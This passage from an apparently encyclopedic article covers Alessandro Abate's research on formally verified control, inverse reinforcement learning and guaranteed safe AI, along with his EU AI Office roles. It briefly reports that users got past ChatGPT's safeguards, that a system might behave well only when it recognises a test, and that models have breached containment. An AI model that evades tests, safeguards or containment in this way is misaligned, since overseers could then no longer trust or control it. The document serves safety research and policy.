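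The robot also needs to know which place to visit next, because its position in a corridor between the two places doesn't alone determine whether it should turn left or right. A 2021 paper by Mingyu Cai, Hasanbeig, Abate and others expanded the state that the robot learns from to include a record of which visits remain, so that it can learn different actions for the same position.

The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, the learned policy satisfies the requirement with the highest probability that any policy could achieve. That probability may still be low. If a faulty wheel sends even the best-controlled robot into the stairwell in one run out of five, the learned policy satisfies the requirement with probability 0.8. The proof for finite models assumes that the robot's sensors identify the relevant places correctly and that training tries every action in every state often enough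 for the learning to converge.

A guarantee about probability also depends on a suitable discount factor, because most reinforcement learning gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a task has a single reward of 1 at the end. A risky route succeeds with probability 0.9 after 2 steps, and a safe one always succeeds after 20. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.99, the risky route is worth 0.9 × 0.99² = 0.88 and the safe one 0.99²⁰ = 0.82, so the robot learns the wrong route. With a factor of 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.98, and it learns the right one.

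For continuous states, the group uses neural networks to estimate the value of each action, but training them may not converge to the best policy. The word "certified" then overstates the result, unless someone verifies the trained policy separately. The theorem also covers only the finished policy, so a robot may enter the stairwell many times while it learns by trial and error. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, restricts exploration near danger during training.

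*DeepLTL* (2025), by Mathias Jackermeier and Abate, trains one policy that can follow new temporal-logic instructions without retraining, including tasks that never end. In experiments, the policy satisfied unseen requirements more often and in fewer steps than earlier methods, but there is no proof that it will satisfy each new one.

### Larger networks and certificates for chance

Recent work addresses the slowest part of the Fossil loop, the solver. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, which Abate and colleagues released in November 2025, presents a method for verifying barrier certificates for systems with a controller. Each certificate is a function, represented by a neural network, that is positive inside the safe region. Near the edge, the controller must always have a command that keeps the function from falling below zero. The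 method computes upper and lower limits on the network's output and slopes over a whole region at once, instead of using a solver to find an exact answer. If the worst value within those limits satisfies the condition, the condition is proved for the whole region. Otherwise, the method splits the region and tries again.

A cruder version of the idea works on the earlier example, where the rate of change of x² + 5y² was −2x² + 8xy − 10y². We want to show that this rate is negative for x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 0.15. The three terms are at most −2, 2.4 and 0, so their sum is at most 0.4, which is not enough to show that it is negative. If we split the region at x = 1.5, the upper bounds on the sum become −2 + 1.8 = −0.2 for the left half and −4.5 + 2.4 = −2.1 for the right. Both are negative, which proves the claim for the whole region. Each piece needs only simple arithmetic, and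 a computer can check many pieces in parallel. In the paper's experiments, the method handled larger networks than earlier ways of checking such functions. However, splitting regions brings back something like a grid, and the number of pieces can still grow quickly with the number of variables.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025), by Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, again addresses the question Abate studied at Berkeley of how likely a system is to stay safe. The simplest certificate of this kind is a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. Its value at the start is an upper limit on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe.

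For example, suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at each step either halves or grows by half, with equal probability, so that on average it stays the same. If 10 or more is unsafe, one tenth of the quantity is a certificate, with a starting value of 0.1. The probability of reaching 10 is therefore at most 0.1 however long the system runs, whereas the Delft error bound needed a time limit. The 2025 paper extends such certificates from simple safety to any requirement in linear temporal logic, including the warehouse robot's endless rounds.

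## AI safety research, stated views and public roles, 2022 to 2026

Abate's earlier methods all check a requirement that someone has already written down. Writing one is manageable for a heated room or a warehouse robot, but much harder for a system that has to act on people's wishes in general. One alternative is to have a program infer people's wishes from their behaviour. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse, a doctoral student in OXCAV, and Abate worked out when this inference fails because the program assumes a wrong model of how people make choices. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at AAAI in 2023, when the conference accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions, according to the University of Oxford's *Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI23 Conference on Artificial Intelligence*.

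### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it. For this it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. Three models are standard:

- Optimality: the person always takes one of the best actions.
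- Boltzmann rationality: the person takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total discounted reward after that action if all later choices are optimal. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person seeks reward but also acts as randomly as possible, with a weight α on the randomness.

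Suppose someone can take a reward worth 1 today or wait ten days for one worth 5. Each day of delay multiplies a reward's value to them by 0.9, so the later reward is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74 today, a gap of 0.74. If β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that they wait e^0.74 = 2.1 times as often as they don't, or about 68% of the time. Given the 68% and the immediate reward's value of 1, a program can run the calculation backwards to recover the gap of 0.74 and then the later reward's value of 5.

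The theorems cover cases where the program's assumptions are wrong. Skalse and Abate used two standards of success. The looser one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the program assumes | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
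|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and it can fail even when the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong α |

In the example, a program that wrongly assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 0.37 instead of 0.74, but still infers that the person prefers to wait. A person who usually takes the immediate reward on impulse, and regrets it, does not meet the condition for the Boltzmann model, and the program would infer that they prefer the smaller reward.

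None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose the program assumes 0.99 a day instead of 0.9. It still infers that the later reward is worth 1.74 today, but it calculates the reward's value on delivery as 1.74 / 0.99¹⁰ = 1.93 instead of 5. An assistant that combines this figure with the person's real discount factor values waiting at only 0.67 and takes the smaller reward, against the person's preference. This matters because, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The models are equally vulnerable to errors about how actions change the state of the world.

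These results require an exact match. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. They showed that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. This disproved, for the worst case, their 2022 presumption that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

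The reason is that some rewards contain large bonuses and penalties that cancel only at one discount factor. Suppose a reward gives 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the two cancel and a program that assumes 0.99 cannot detect them. At 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so each visit yields a surplus of 10, much larger than an ordinary reward of about 1.

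Few real preferences look like this, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the set still includes the true reward. Their result about small errors in the observed behaviour applies to more everyday cases, because people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, while someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, inspect the rewards it produces and perhaps combine it with other sources of data.

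### Guaranteed safe AI

If a system pursues a wrongly inferred reward, a proof that it does so correctly is still valid, but it proves the wrong thing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, treat the choice of requirement as one of three parts of a general approach to AI safety:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
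- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

Abate is one of the paper's 17 authors and one of its nine "contributing authors". Dalrymple and Skalse led the drafting, so the paper shows the kind of approach Abate supports but not his opinion on each claim.

His Berkeley work on probabilistic safety already had the three parts. The equations for the room were the world model, the temperature band was the specification and the backward recursion was the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same approach to far more capable systems. One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model would relate molecular structures to disease, its specification would exclude sequences that could help someone make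 a pathogen, and its verifier would check that the risk from each accepted sequence stays below a set limit.

They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only because it recognises the test. They even slightly overstate what testing can show. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without an intervention. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million would take about three million miles without an intervention.

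The main objection, which the paper discusses, is that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list a range of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do, and the verifier can check every one. This is safer than a single prediction, but if the list includes everything people might do, few useful systems will pass.

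More generally, they reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that is 0.90 over 100 steps but only 0.37 over 1,000, which is still a correct guarantee but too weak to be much use. The paper also recommends approving systems for limited periods, monitoring them for signs that the model is wrong and keeping a safe backup ready.

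Another reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because the system's own model may be a neural network that nobody can inspect, and finding one plan that works takes less knowledge than ruling out everything that could go wrong. The best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. Those in a world model may still be false, but they are at least explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

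Specifications raise a similar problem, because nobody has a precise definition of "harm", and a powerful system that optimises an easily measured substitute may find the cases where the two differ. Learning the specification from human behaviour faces difficulties identified by Skalse and Abate, whose results the paper cites. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to draft and criticise such statements. They also list tasks with narrow specifications, such as building a computer that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

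Later assessments support the narrow uses of formal verification more than the broad ambition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a promising direction but says that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends formal verification for the software and infrastructure around AI systems, where coding agents may make proofs much easier to produce. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any sound verification system, however much computing power it has, will fail on some cases that contain too much information for it. Engineers can still design particular systems to be easy to verify.

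### SAINT

Dalrymple worked at ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme pursues the same combination of world models and proofs. Abate leads one of the programme's projects, SAINT ("Safe AI ageNTs – Formal Certification of AI Agents in the world"), which aims to certify autonomous AI systems. ARIA gave the project £234,000, according to the University of Oxford's *ARIA-funded research projects set to facilitate advancements in AI*. The team is developing what it calls "neural synthesis", which builds on the group's work on certificates and Fossil.

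SAINT is part of the programme's theory strand, in which researchers design mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Mirco Giacobbe, who has written with Abate on certificates for systems that involve chance, leads a related project in the same strand. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still listed both projects as active in August 2026, though several neighbouring projects had closed by then.

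ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine-learning part of a general-purpose system with verifiable safety guarantees, but cancelled this work in a "strategic pivot", as the archived calls in its *Safeguarded AI* show. The £59 million programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems those computers control. It thus places more emphasis on using AI to produce proofs about infrastructure, a use that *AI Security Priorities* also favours.

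### His statement on existential risk

Abate's most direct public statement on AI safety is in *Alessandro Abate*, a short, undated profile from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. When the institute asked why he cares about "AI existential safety", he answered from an engineering perspective. Aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure already require assurance that systems are safe, and he thinks AI now needs it too, especially where machines interact with people. Researchers already study such assurance for single systems such as self-driving cars, but he expects it to matter more for groups of interacting systems, particularly when people are involved.

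He was reserved about existential risk itself. He called it "admittedly perhaps draconian to think of existential risks as we speak", apparently meaning that the idea is extreme. He added that engineers and computer scientists should still be aware that AI's development and reach could escalate. He cited his group's projects on safe reinforcement learning as examples of relevant research, including learning under logical constraints and learning with several agents.

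The profile's tone differs from that of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which opens its argument with experts' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human survival. The profile is undated, so the difference does not show that he changed his mind. He did not give the institute a probability of catastrophe or a forecast of when very capable systems might arrive, and he did not discuss regulation or whether companies should slow development.

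### The AI Act Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed the 60 independent experts on the AI Act Scientific Panel, including Abate. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, named him as one of ten members with ties to the network. The panel focuses on general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). It alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises on how to classify and evaluate models. Members serve in a personal capacity for a renewable two-year term. The Commission allowed at most three members from any country, and Abate is one of three Italians.

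Loss of control has taken up much of the panel's time so far. At a special meeting on 9 October, members discussed incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

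The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and members discussed what to work on in evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, weapons-related risks and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not attribute questions or ideas to individuals, so Abate's contribution is unknown.

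### Lead Scientific Adviser

The AI Office had wanted a lead scientific adviser since it opened in May 2024. That June, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024) reported that this post and the head of AI safety post were vacant. The Commission at one stage looked for an adviser among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that few officials were likely to have the necessary credentials, and warned that the office would struggle to recruit other scientists without a well-qualified adviser.

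Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission had advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but still had not filled it in May 2025. The Commission preferred a European. In 2023 it had chosen an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the adviser's post was still empty on 19 December 2025, when the AI Office finally found a head of AI safety.

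Abate's appointment therefore came at least a year and a half after the office opened. The University of Oxford had posted an undated announcement of it online by 15 August 2026. As an Italian professor from outside the Commission, he met both the Commission's preference and the critics' main demand.

According to the advertisement, the adviser would lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focus on testing and evaluating models with the safety unit. Oxford describes the job more modestly, as supporting the office's scientific assessment of models and its work on innovation and testing. Either way, much of the work concerns testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient on its own for the most dangerous systems. Abate's experience with proofs should help him judge how much a test result establishes. But his group can compute certificates only for systems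 much smaller than the models he now has to assess.

It is unclear how the post fits with his other duties. The Commission's list of panel members, updated on 5 November 2026, still includes him. If the list is current, he works for the AI Office while sitting on the independent panel that advises it. Oxford did not mention the panel in its announcement, or say whether the adviser's post is full-time or who will take over any of his university work. His planned move to the Cambridge chair adds another commitment.

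Abate, in *Alessandro Abate*, his university biography, gives several of his other current posts. The table shows the date of the latest source for each role:

| Role | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Scientific Adviser, AI Office | University of Oxford | Online by 15 August 2026 |
| Member, AI Act Scientific Panel | European Commission | 5 November 2026 |
| Professor and Deputy Head of Department, Oxford | Abate | Online in July 2026 |
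| Fellow and Tutor, St Hugh's College | Abate | Online in July 2026 |
| Faculty Fellow, Alan Turing Institute | Abate | Online in July 2026 |
| ELLIS Fellow | ELLIS | 3 June 2026 |
| Leader of SAINT | ARIA | Online in August 2026 |
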